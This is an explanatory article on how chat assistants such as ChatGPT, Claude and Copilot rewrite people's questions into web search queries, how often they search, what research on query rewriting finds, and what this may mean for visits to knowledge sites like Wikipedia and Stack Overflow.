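# Chat assistants and web search: query rewriting, where people take their questions, and traffic to knowledge sites

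## Three ways a language model can stand between a question and the web

A chat assistant is a product in which a language model answers questions in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are well-known examples. Most of them can also search the web. When an assistant searches, it usually turns what the person typed into different text, a step called query rewriting, and sends that text to a search engine. It then reads the results itself and writes an answer.

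Before assistants, a person with a factual question typically typed a few words into a search engine and opened one or two of the links. Many websites came to depend on those visits. Among them are knowledge sites, whose main product is information: encyclopedias such as Wikipedia, question-and-answer forums, news sites and software documentation. People worry that an assistant will use a site's page to answer a question without the person ever visiting the site, and they may well be partly right. But "asking an AI" covers several quite different arrangements, which affect the site differently.

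### What a search engine does

A search engine does most of its work before anyone asks anything. Google describes three stages. In the first, automated programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download the text, images and video they find. In the second, Google's software analyses each page, groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent the group and may store it in the index, a large database spread across thousands of computers. The last stage begins when a person types a query into the search box. The engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the person's location, language and device, so "bicycle repair shops" brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. The person then sees a results page, which is a ranked list of links, often with advertisements and other boxes around it.

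Few people typed full questions into the search box. Users of older retrieval systems were mostly professionals with some training in phrasing queries, according to *The search user experience* (2008), a textbook section from Cambridge University Press. Web users had no such training, and their searches averaged between two and three keywords. Someone who wanted to know how many calories a banana has would type "banana calories". Pang and Kumar (2011), in *Search in the Lost Sense of "Query"*, offer a likely reason: shorter queries fetched more results, and the content words determined which pages counted as relevant, while "how many" and "in a" contributed little. In The American Scholar's *Well, Hey There, Search*, Fred Mailhot, a computational linguist at the search company Ask.com, says that search engines taught people to enter "unstructured strings of nouns".

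*Questions vs. Queries in Informational Search Tasks* (White, Richardson and Yih) found that by the early 2010s two large search engines did equally well with keywords and with full questions, yet people still typed keywords for about 70% of searches that had a question behind them. People had been turning their own questions into keywords for years, and they seem to have kept doing it after they no longer needed to.

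### Why sites want the visit

Crawlers generally copy pages without paying for them. Most site owners allow this because search results bring visitors to their sites. A visit that begins with a link from a search engine or an assistant is called a referral, and it can benefit the site in several ways.

Advertising revenue depends most directly on visits. Advertisers pay when a person loads the page or clicks the ad, so a page that nobody opens earns nothing, even if many people learn what was on it. Newspapers that sell subscriptions also need visits, because few people pay for a paper they have never read, and many first see the request to subscribe on a free article they found through search. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, relies largely on donations and asks for them in banners on Wikipedia's pages. Software companies publish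 documentation partly because a developer looking up a function may notice the paid product next to it.

Wikipedia and forums such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, also get their content from visitors. Someone arrives to read, notices a wrong date or a question they can answer, and writes a correction or a reply. Very few readers ever do this, so a forum that loses a thousand visits might lose no contributors, or it might lose someone who would have answered questions for ten years.

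Publishers that made deals with AI companies hoped to gain from the new products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), which announced ChatGPT's web search, quotes Pam Wasserstein, the president of Vox Media, on "expanding the reach of publishers like ourselves". But a publisher can reach more readers without getting more visits, because people who see its name beside an answer may never load its page.

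### What a model can answer without looking anything up

A language model on its own has no index to consult. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained how these models work in its remedies opinion in the American government's antitrust case against Google. A model learns to predict the next token (a short word or small unit of language) from the tokens before it. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, mostly from public web pages, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its predictions reflect that text. They then train it further for particular tasks, such as answering questions. If someone asks what year Abraham Lincoln was born, the model produces 1809 because that is the most likely continuation. It does not open a page about Lincoln, and it has retained only part of what such pages contained.

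A model relying only on its training data has no information about later events. In the court's example, a model with data up to October 2024 could not answer a question about Taylor Swift's 2025 engagement to Travis Kelce. The model reproduces facts that appear often in the data reasonably accurately, and obscure ones less so. When it lacks a fact, it may produce a plausible false one, which the industry calls a hallucination.

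Leading models may get facts wrong more often because they fail to recall them than because they never encoded them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two. A model has encoded a fact if it can supply it when given the passage the fact came from. To count as recalling the fact, it must also answer plain questions about it in different wordings and from both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of a set of facts from Wikipedia, but they could not recall 25–33% unless they first generated intermediate reasoning. Newer models also still fail fairly often on harder questions. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), an independent testing firm's benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, the best model answered 68% of the questions correctly.

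### One question, three arrangements

A person who half remembers a history lesson might type, "what treaty ended the war between Sweden and Russia in the 1700s, and who lost land?"

The person asking probably doesn't realize that Sweden and Russia fought more than one war in that century. The Treaty of Nystad ended the Great Northern War in 1721. Sweden gave up Estonia, Livonia, Ingria and part of southeastern Finland, while Russia returned most of Finland, which it had occupied, and paid two million silver riksdaler. Sweden lost more land to Russia in a later, shorter war, which ended in 1743 with the Treaty of Åbo. The question's wording fits either treaty, though most people who ask it probably want Nystad.

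The model does the least when it only rewrites the person's question as a search query, perhaps "Treaty of Nystad 1721 territorial changes", and the search engine returns a page of links. The person opens one and reads the answer on the source page, so the site gets a visitor who might look at an advertisement, donate or correct a mistake. The model still has some influence over what the person finds. That query already assumes 1721, and someone who sees only links about Nystad may never hear of the Treaty of Åbo. A broader query, such as "Sweden Russia peace treaties 18th century", would leave the choice of treaty to the person.

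Google's *Web Guide*, an experiment launched in July 2025, comes close to this. A version of the Gemini model sends several related searches at once, a technique called fan-out, and sorts the resulting links into groups. The match is not exact because a person could read only the headings and summaries, which appear before each couple of links according to 9to5Google's *Google ‘Web Guide’ lab uses AI to organize the Search results page* (2025).

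Search and answer is probably what most people mean when they say an assistant looked something up. The model writes one or more queries, a search tool returns pages or extracts, and the model uses that text to compose a reply, for example that Sweden lost its Baltic provinces in the Treaty of Nystad in 1721. Engineers call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. A Microsoft witness told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the company's chatbot writes a query and sends it to the Bing search engine, which returns results "just as if you were a human". AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google usually places above its links, work in much the same way, although people reach them through a search engine.

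In search and answer, the software receives the source page and gives the person a reply. A retrieved page is one that the search tool returns to the assistant. A citation is a link to a source that the person sees in or beside the answer. If the person follows the citation, the site gets a referral. Otherwise it gets at most an automated request, which brings no subscription or donation. It may not get even that, because a search tool can supply text that a crawler collected earlier. The model may also receive only part of a page. For example, Google supplies its Gemini models through an internal system named FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than an ordinary Google search and returns abbreviated results.

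The model's existing knowledge matters in this arrangement too, because the model chooses the query. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model unfamiliar with the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find pages about something else. Similarly, in the treaty example, a model that knows only of Nystad may search only for Nystad.

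An answer from memory involves no search. The Treaty of Nystad probably appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model produces the name, the date and the territories directly. An encyclopedia entry names the treaty first and the war afterwards, so this is a reverse question as Calderon and colleagues define it, the kind whose answers are harder for models to recall, but the event is famous enough that a current model should answer correctly. Neither the person nor the software opens a source page when the question is asked. A crawler may have downloaded one months or years before, along with many others about the same war, and there is usually no way to tell which of them contributed most to the answer.

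Search and answer is easy to confuse with an answer from memory because the person types the same sentence into the same box. ChatGPT's search feature came with an automatic setting that decided from the question whether to search, unless the person pressed the search button. Citations only partly help to tell the two apart. *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page, says only that replies based on a web search "may include citations", so a reply without links could have come from either.

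### The claim as a chain of four questions

The claim about assistants and knowledge sites is roughly that models turn people's questions into searches and go through the results for them, so people stop visiting the sites and the sites decline. It raises four separate questions.

1. Does the model rewrite what a person asks into search queries?
2. Do people route their questions through it, when they could use a search engine or go directly to a site?
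3. Do visits to knowledge sites fall because of this?
4. Do the sites suffer, in income, in contributors or in what they publish?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. An assistant could rewrite queries very well while most people still took their treaty questions to Google. Heavy use of assistants would not settle the second question either, because much of that use may have nothing to do with looking things up. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that chatbots and search engines overlap only in part, since people also use chatbots to compose text, write code and create images. Someone who wants a birthday poem would not have opened an encyclopedia anyway, but a programmer who wants ten lines of code might well have gone to a forum.

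Getting from the second question to the third requires knowing what the person would have done without the assistant. If they would have searched and opened a page about Nystad, the assistant has replaced a visit, which is called substitution. If they would never have looked for an answer, the site has lost nothing. The reply may also make them curious enough about the Great Northern War to go and read about it. This is complementarity, where using an assistant causes visits that would not otherwise have happened. A fall in a site's traffic could have causes other than chat assistants. For example, an AI Overview can answer the treaty question for a person who has never opened a chat assistant.

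Even a proven fall in visits would not answer the fourth question, because visits differ so much in value. A reader who glances at a date and leaves after ten seconds earns an advertising-funded site a small sum and usually brings Wikipedia nothing. A reader who would have noticed that the date was wrong is worth far more, but each counts as one visit.

An assistant can also replace a visit to a site without rewriting a query, because an answer from memory can do so just as completely as a reply that draws on twenty retrieved pages. Site owners could therefore lose traffic even if assistants seldom search. Rewriting every question, meanwhile, need not reduce visits if people then open the links themselves.

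## Turning a question into search queries

Researchers also call query rewriting "query reformulation", or "query expansion" when the new text keeps the original question and adds to it. Rewriting covers at least five tasks, and a method that does one well may be useless or harmful for another.

The most familiar kind of rewriting is shortening, which turns the question about the treaty between Sweden and Russia into something like "treaty Sweden Russia 1700s". *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial assistants shorten questions considerably. A rewriter may also lengthen the query by adding related terms, such as "ceded" and "territory", which a page about a treaty is more likely to use than "lost land".

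Resolving references matters once a conversation is under way. If the person next asks "did they ever get it back?", searching for those words alone will find nothing useful, so the model has to write something like "Did Sweden regain the Baltic provinces after 1721?" Splitting breaks a question into parts that need separate searches. To find out whether the king who lost the war outlived the tsar who won it, a model has to look up when each man died.

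The last job is to write the kind of passage a good page would probably contain, so that the search engine can look for pages that resemble it. The passage may well be wrong, but the method relies on even a wrong answer resembling the right page more than the question does.

### A worked example with keyword scoring

BM25 is a formula for scoring pages by the words they share with a query, and researchers still use it as their standard comparison. Rare words earn a page more points than common ones, each repetition of a word earns less than the one before, and long pages get a discount. The score of a page is the sum, over the words in the query, of

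IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length ÷ average length))

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page. IDF is the word's weight, ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repeating the word stops adding to the score, and b controls how much a page's length lowers it. The example below uses k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, taken from *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025).

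All the counts in this example are made up. A collection has 10,000 pages, including an encyclopedia entry on the Treaty of Nystad and a history of a Swedish farm. Both pages are of average length, so the length discount has no effect. A word counts for its weight if it appears once on a page, 1.31 times its weight if it appears twice, and 1.46 times if it appears three times. The person types the whole treaty question.

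| Word | Pages containing it | Weight | Nystad page: times, points | Farm page: times, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treaty | 200 | 3.91 | 3, 5.71 | 0 |
| Sweden | 150 | 4.20 | 3, 6.13 | 2, 5.50 |
| Russia | 300 | 3.50 | 3, 5.12 | 0 |
| war | 1,500 | 1.90 | 2, 2.49 | 1, 1.90 |
| ended | 1,200 | 2.12 | 0 | 1, 2.12 |
| 1700s | 60 | 5.11 | 0 | 2, 6.69 |
| lost | 900 | 2.41 | 0 | 2, 3.15 |
| land | 1,000 | 2.30 | 0 | 3, 3.36 |
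| Total | | | 19.5 | 22.7 |

The table leaves out "what", "the", "who" and other small words, which appear on so many pages that they add little to either score. The farm page scores higher, although it never mentions a treaty. The encyclopedia page has "1721", "concluded", "ceded" and "provinces" where the person typed "1700s", "ended", "lost" and "land", so half the words in the table add nothing to its score.

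Shortening the query to "treaty Sweden Russia" reverses the order, and the Nystad page scores 17.0 while the farm page scores 5.5. If the rewriter also adds "Nystad", which appears on only four pages in the collection and three times on this one, the page's score rises to 28.2. A longer query can therefore beat a shorter one if the right page uses the extra words. People's own long queries often don't meet that condition. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) reports that they have typically retrieved worse results than short ones on the same engine, because some words in a long query matter much more than others.

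### From relevance feedback to invented answers

Programs rewrote queries long before language models could. In relevance feedback, which dates from around 1970, a person marks some results as useful and the program adds words from them to the query. A later version removes the manual step by treating the top few results as useful.

That assumption helps only a little. Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, tested a version called RM3 with BM25. They measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant pages rank near the top of the first ten results. RM3 raised the score from 0.506 to 0.522 on 43 web queries. On a set of deliberately hard queries, it lowered the score from 0.285 to 0.251, probably because the first results were poor and RM3 copied words from them.

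In a conversation, a follow-up question may not make sense on its own. In 2019 Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber published CANARD, a dataset that pairs about 40,000 such questions with versions that people rewrote to stand alone. Models could learn from the pairs how to replace words like "they" and "it" with what they referred to. Two years later OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, both wrote queries and read the results. It learned to imitate the searches, clicks and quotations of people who researched questions in a text-only browser. Microsoft offered the public something similar in February 2023, when it added chat to Bing.

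Later in 2023, Ma and colleagues published Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, which uses a separate small model for rewriting. The small model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, a larger model answers from them, and the small model is rewarded if the answer is good. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023), a survey, explains that rewriting has no error measure of its own, so a rewriter has to be trained indirectly, using the ranking of the results or the final answer.

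Two other methods from this period, Query2doc and HyDE, search with an answer made up by a model. In Query2doc, the model writes a short passage that answers the question. BM25 then searches with the passage and several copies of the question, which is repeated so that the passage does not outweigh it.

HyDE needs a different kind of search engine, a dense retriever, which matches texts by meaning. The retriever converts every page into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the query the same way and returns the pages with the nearest embeddings. HyDE also converts the invented passage, averages its embedding with the question's, and searches with the average.

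*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested Query2doc and HyDE on fact-checking, where the task is to find evidence for or against a claim. On 6,666 claims about facts in Wikipedia, with passages written by GPT-4o-mini, Query2doc raised the share of evidence in the first five results from 31% to 36.4%, and HyDE raised it from 26.8% to 37.3%.

Much of that gain may come from what the model memorized in training. For about three quarters of the claims, the Query2doc passage contained a statement that followed from the real evidence, so the model could apparently produce the answer without searching. The method found 40.5% of the evidence for those claims and 23.8% for the rest, which is less than plain BM25 found across all the claims. The remaining claims may be harder to search for, which could explain some of the difference. Still, people often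 search for obscure or new information, and the generated passage is least likely to help with that.

### Training a model to search

Nobody can write down the one correct query for a question, but it is easy to check whether a query found the right page. Reinforcement learning uses such checks to reward the model. The model tries many queries, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. Wang, Macdonald and Ounis applied this method to query rewriting in *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval* (2020), two years before ChatGPT came out.

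In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only 3 billion parameters in this way. The model reasons about the question, writes a query, and receives a reward based on how many relevant documents the engine returns. On PubMed, a search engine for medical literature, the original queries found 10.4% of the relevant publications within the first 3,000 results, GPT-4o's rewrites found less than 20%, and the trained model's found 65.1%. PubMed suits the method unusually well because precise combinations of AND and OR make a large difference there, and few people or models write them well without practice.

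The Search-R1 method goes further and trains one model to search and to answer. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe a simple loop:

1. The model reasons in text about what it needs to know.
2. If it lacks something, it writes a query between two special markers.
3. A program stops the model, runs the search and pastes the top three passages into the text.
4. The model reads on, then either searches again or gives its final answer.

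The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. Nobody shows the model what a good query looks like. Training also skips the pasted passages, since the model did not write them. When training included them, the average score in the main test fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

That test covered seven sets of questions and used a dense retriever to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 30.4% correctly on average when it searched once with the original question, and 43.1% after Search-R1 training. Some of the improvement comes from learning to answer, because training without any search raised the model's score from 18.1% to 27.6%. The gain was larger on MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts (5.8% to 19.6%), than on TriviaQA, which consists mostly of single-fact questions (58.5% to 63.8%).

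*ReSearch* (2025) came out the same month with much the same idea, and it also used no examples of good reasoning. Agents have since become more elaborate. The agent in *Harness-1* (2026) breaks a question into constraints, can send up to five different queries at once, keeps a list of promising documents and checks claims against them. It runs for at most 40 turns.

Training made Search-R1 search more often, but later work has tended to reduce unnecessary searching. In *KARL* (2026), searches shrank most on questions the model could already solve. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that a medical search agent made fewer redundant searches after reinforcement learning. It also scored 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points higher on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, a test built from hard-to-find facts, than it had after earlier training on examples.

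*A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents' queries were mostly about as long as people's. People usually give up after rephrasing a query two or three times, while the longest agent run reached 186 steps.

Long runs of searches seldom succeed. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave six models the same 830 hard questions, the same documents and the same dense retriever. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% correctly with a median of 14 searches per question, whereas gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Models that found more of the necessary evidence were more accurate, and when a model found that evidence, it mostly did so early. When a model failed, it often kept searching for a long time without finding anything new.

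### How much a modern engine still needs

Rewriting looks essential in the BM25 example because BM25 matches words and ignores meaning. A dense retriever treats "lost land" and "ceded territory" as similar. This fits White and colleagues' finding that two large search engines did as well with full questions as with keywords. If an engine accepts a whole question, shortening it should add little.

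Bigdeli and colleagues provide the best test of this, because they ran ten rewriting methods on three kinds of engine and held everything else fixed. The engines were BM25, the dense retriever BGE, and SPLADE++, a neural engine that adds related terms by itself. GPT-4.1 wrote the rewrites. The scores below are nDCG@10 on the same 43 web queries as before.

| Engine | Original query | With added keywords (GenQREnsemble) | With an invented answer (Query2doc) |
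|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.687 |
| SPLADE++ | 0.731 | 0.686 | 0.700 |
| BGE | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.728 |

Rewriting brings BM25 nearly to the level the neural engines reach with the original query. It makes SPLADE++ slightly worse and BGE slightly better, though with so few queries these small differences could be chance. On a second set of 54 queries, no method beat the original query on SPLADE++, but Query2doc raised BGE's score from 0.677 to 0.739. Invented answers can therefore still help an engine that matches meaning. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (2023) had found a similar pattern across 24 retrieval models, with expansion improving the weaker ones and generally harming the stronger ones.

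DeepRetrieval reports a similar result. Its trained rewriter, which was so effective on PubMed, raised BGE's score on Wikipedia fact-checking only from 82.5 to 84.1 out of 100. Rewriting with GPT-4o, which lacked that training, lowered the score to 72.2. BGE had already been trained on examples of that task, so rewriting could lower its score much more than raise it.

Search engines therefore no longer need keywords for plain, self-contained questions. Some questions still gain a lot from rewriting, mostly for reasons that have little to do with keywords. A follow-up such as "did they ever get it back?" lacks the words any engine would need. A question with several linked parts may have no single page that answers it, which is probably why Search-R1 gained so much on MuSiQue even with a dense retriever. In Liu and Zhu's test, models using the same engine found anywhere from 52% to 79% of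 the decisive documents.

Vocabulary can still matter. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) tested rewriting with dense retrievers on research papers about COVID-19. One query used "2019-nCOV", an early name for the virus, while most of the papers used "COVID-19". Replacing the name raised that query's score from 0.32 to 0.87. Across all 50 queries, rewriting improved scores by 5.1%, which was only just statistically significant.

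### When rewriting makes things worse

On financial questions, Kotte found that the same rewriting lowered scores by 9.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model was given an ordinary instruction to make each query clearer and add context, but it replaced words that were already right with plausible alternatives. It changed "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" (a Roth IRA is an American retirement account) to "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?" The right page used "transfer" throughout, and it dropped out of the top ten. The model also turned a personal finance question about "taking over payments" into one about e-commerce platforms.

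One possible remedy is to rewrite only the queries that need it. *Your Dense Retriever is Secretly an Expeditious Reasoner* (2025) describes a system that passes only some queries to a language model and imitates the effect of rewriting for the others. It kept or improved the quality of the results with less computation. Kotte tried a similar approach less successfully, using a program trained to predict harmful rewrites that did only slightly better than chance. Even choosing the better version of each financial query every time would have raised the score by only three points.

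Searching with an invented answer, as HyDE does, can do more harm than searching with a bad synonym. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has an assistant named chATLAS that searches more than 30,000 documents, many of them internal, for the roughly 6,000 members of its ATLAS experiment. Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026), in *chATLAS*, report that HyDE raised recall, the share of the right documents that a search finds, but often added invented context. They give no figures for either effect. The invented context is unsurprising, because a general-purpose model wasn't trained on most of these documents and has to make up what they might say.

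The team left HyDE out of the running system. A small model now corrects spelling and turns follow-up questions into self-contained ones, and a more aggressive rewriting option is off by default. The team had more success when it changed the documents. A model wrote a short description of each passage's context, which the system stored with the passage. These descriptions and retraining the embedding model on ATLAS material together more than doubled how often the right document came first on the most difficult source.

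Abe and colleagues tested how a model's lack of knowledge affects query expansion by sorting web questions according to whether Llama 3 8B, which wrote the expansions, could answer them unaided. With BM25, adding a Query2doc passage raised the score (out of 100) by 4.0 points on questions the model could answer and lowered it by 1.1 on those it could not. With a dense retriever, the passage lowered the score on both groups, by 8.2 and 14.1 points respectively. Llama 3 8B is a small, old model, and a current one would have the knowledge more often, but the problem would remain for more obscure questions.

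Better knowledge does not settle an ambiguous question either. Besides Nystad and Åbo, the treaty question fits the Treaty of Värälä of 1790, which ended a third war between Sweden and Russia and left the border unchanged. If the person meant that war, the answer is that nobody lost land. A model that searches for "Treaty of Nystad 1721" is guessing which treaty the person meant. In the BM25 example, the word "Nystad" raised one page's score to 28.2, while a page about Åbo that used "treaty", "Sweden" and "Russia" just as often would stay at 17.0.

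The problem is easy to miss because the guess is probably right. On web searches with at least four possible subtopics, Abe and colleagues found that adding keywords to a BM25 query raised the score for the top ten results from 44.1 to 55.4. But the share of relevant pages found in the first hundred results fell from 58.8% to 41.4%, and many of the other readings disappeared from the list. Training may encourage this. With a reward like Search-R1's and "Treaty of Nystad" as the only accepted answer, a model would get the full reward for naming Nystad and nothing for naming all three treaties.

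A model can avoid guessing by starting with a broad query, then either searching once for each war it finds or asking the person which one they meant. This takes up to four searches, when one would have satisfied most people.

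## What deployed assistants do between question and answer

OpenAI's help page on web search gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT, "what's the latest on the development of drugs that target CCR8 for cancer?" (CCR8 is a protein on the surface of some immune cells.) ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the results, it might search for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, an experimental drug, so ChatGPT presumably found the name in the first results.

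Google, Microsoft and Anthropic describe similar steps in their own products, but they choose their own examples, and examples can't show how often something happens. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 are more useful for estimating frequency because the researchers had records of the searches that assistants made.

### What the companies say they send

OpenAI says that when ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it "typically rewrites your query into one or more targeted queries". Those queries can include information that was not in the question. If someone in San Francisco asks for good restaurants "near me", ChatGPT estimates their location from their IP address and may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". If it has also saved a memory that the person is vegan, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI says it does not give the search provider the IP address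 itself or any account information.

Microsoft's Copilot assistant rewrites queries partly to protect privacy. Businesses use Copilot with confidential documents, and few would want a search engine to receive an employee's whole request. Microsoft says Copilot sends Bing only a few words from the request, not all of it, unless the request is very short, such as "local weather". In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee writes that the firm is considering buying a company called Fabrikam and asks about its finances and strategy. Copilot sends "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", and leaves out the acquisition. The protection is only partial, because in another example Copilot adds the main theme of an internal strategy document to the query. Copilot Chat lists the exact queries with its answer for 24 hours, so employees can check what was sent.

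Google uses fan-out. In its example, "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", the model might send three queries at once: one about the best weedkillers, one about removing weeds without chemicals, and one about preventing weeds. None of these repeats the question. The first two suit people with opposite views about chemicals, and the third covers prevention, which the person did not ask about. For the treaty question, fan-out could cover all three wars. Google's *AI features and your website* says that AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, "may use" fan-out, so it may not happen every time.

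Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build products on Claude, gives the simplest example of query rewriting. Its sample query is "claude shannon birth date", the kind of string people have typed into search engines for decades. Anthropic says a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison of several things can take ten or more.

### Deciding whether to search

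Assistants often answer without searching, whereas a program that only rewrote queries would search for every question. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for recent events, current prices, and people or organizations whose details may have changed, but answers from memory questions about established facts, mathematics, basic science or coding concepts. By that rule, Claude would answer both the treaty question and a question about Claude Shannon's birth date from memory. Shannon was born in 1916, so Anthropic's own example doesn't follow the rule.

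Amani and colleagues measured how often assistants search in ordinary use. They recruited 613 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, so the participants requested their chat histories and donated them. This produced 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, about 84% of them with ChatGPT.

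The assistants searched the web in 5.8% of turns (48,703 of roughly 845,000), where a turn is one message from a person and the reply to it. ChatGPT searched in 6.1% of turns and Claude in 2.6%. The histories go back to 2023, when assistants rarely searched, and the share has risen steadily since, so the current share is higher than 5.8%. Many of the other turns presumably needed no search, because the person wanted a paragraph translated or was making conversation.

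How often an assistant searched depended heavily on the topic. Questions about travel, weather, shopping and events led to the most searches, and those about programming, mathematics and language were among those that led to the fewest. The low search rate for programming is awkward for sites like Stack Overflow, because their old answers may well be in the training data that ChatGPT relies on when it doesn't search.

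Differences between assistants in these histories could come from their users, who ask different things. Amani and colleagues therefore sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. They scored each answer's factuality from 1 to 5, and also had the models answer with search switched off.

| Model | Prompts it searched for | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Factuality on prompts it didn't search for |
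|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat on identical prompts. These numbers are not estimates of everyday use, because the researchers chose 500 prompts for which ChatGPT had originally searched and 500 for which it had not. They also used the companies' developer interfaces, where the products' usual instructions may not apply.

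Companies give their models written instructions on when to search, and these make some difference. Outsiders have extracted and published the instructions for several OpenAI models. Those for o4-mini, an older reasoning model, include the advice to "err on the side of over-browsing". When Amani and colleagues gave the o4-mini instructions to GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 169 prompts, up from 140. When they gave o4-mini the more cautious GPT-5.3-chat instructions, it searched for 478, down from 634. Even with the instructions swapped, o4-mini searched nearly three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the difference seems to come from how OpenAI trained the models.

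Searching improved factuality by 0.5 to 0.7 points for three of the four models. Claude's answers became more complete with search, but slightly less factual and less relevant. Claude may have searched for many things it already knew, since its answers without search were better than the other models' when each was judged on the prompts it had searched for. But Claude's factuality fell by only 0.12 points, and the scores are rough. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, assigned them, and its factuality score was within one point of the human rating for only 67% of the 30 answers that people also rated.

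All four models also scored higher on prompts they chose to answer without searching than on prompts they answered with search results. Amani and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that models judge fairly well when they can do without a search, but the prompts answered without one were probably also easier. They may also have included more creative requests, for which the researchers told the scoring model to treat factuality as internal consistency.

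### What the queries look like

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, studied ChatGPT's searches more closely. They took 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, from a public collection of real requests to assistants that search. Between March and July 2026 they put the questions to four versions of ChatGPT, usually about twenty times each. They read the queries, retrieved pages and citations from the data that ChatGPT's servers stream to the browser while ChatGPT writes an answer.

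In the table, a search call is one use of the search tool and can include several queries. The Instant versions answer quickly, and the Thinking version reasons for longer before answering.

| ChatGPT version | Queries per run | Search calls per run | Runs that reused the exact question | Main pages retrieved | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 1.18 | 5.5% | 39.4 | 5.9 |
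| 5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0% | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| 5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 3.20 | 0% | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| 5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 1.04 | 0% | 23.5 | 6.5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. OpenAI retired 5.2 Instant and 5.4 Thinking before the researchers had finished, so those versions answered only 32 and 30 of the questions, and for 5.3 Instant the stream showed the queries in only 1,339 of 1,600 runs. Even so, ChatGPT clearly almost never searched for a question exactly as typed. Leaving out one word counts as a change, so a rewritten query may still be very close to the original.

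In the donated conversations, most queries were much shorter than the messages that prompted them. Nearly 80% of the messages had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Amani and colleagues note that the queries were still longer than people's own searches, which typically have two to four words. But their figure for people dates from 2009, and *A Picture of Agentic Search* found little difference between the two.

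Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the terms in an assistant's first search query to the conversation so far and about 30% to the latest message (the two evidently overlap). One would expect this if assistants spend much of their effort on follow-up questions like "did they ever get it back?" The model's own knowledge supplied only a small share of the terms, though the share grew in later queries.

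OpenAI's CCR8 example, where the second query uses a name from the first results, is somewhat unusual. In ChatGPT and Claude, most new words in later queries came from the conversation and few came from search results. In Grok, noticeably more came from the results. These proportions are approximate because the model may already have known a word that appears in a search result.

ChatGPT often changed the language of the query too. For Chinese questions, it searched only in English in 67% of runs with 5.3 Instant and 70% with 5.5 Instant, whereas with 5.2 Instant it searched in both Chinese and English in 97% of runs. When every query is in English, a Chinese page is unlikely to turn up, even if it answers the question perfectly.

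In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time and read the results before writing the next. Grok averaged 4.6 queries per prompt, ChatGPT 3.1, DeepSeek 2.6 and Claude 1.8. Grok and DeepSeek sent only one query at a time when the researchers used the developer interface, so whether an assistant sends several at once seems to depend on product decisions as much as on the model.

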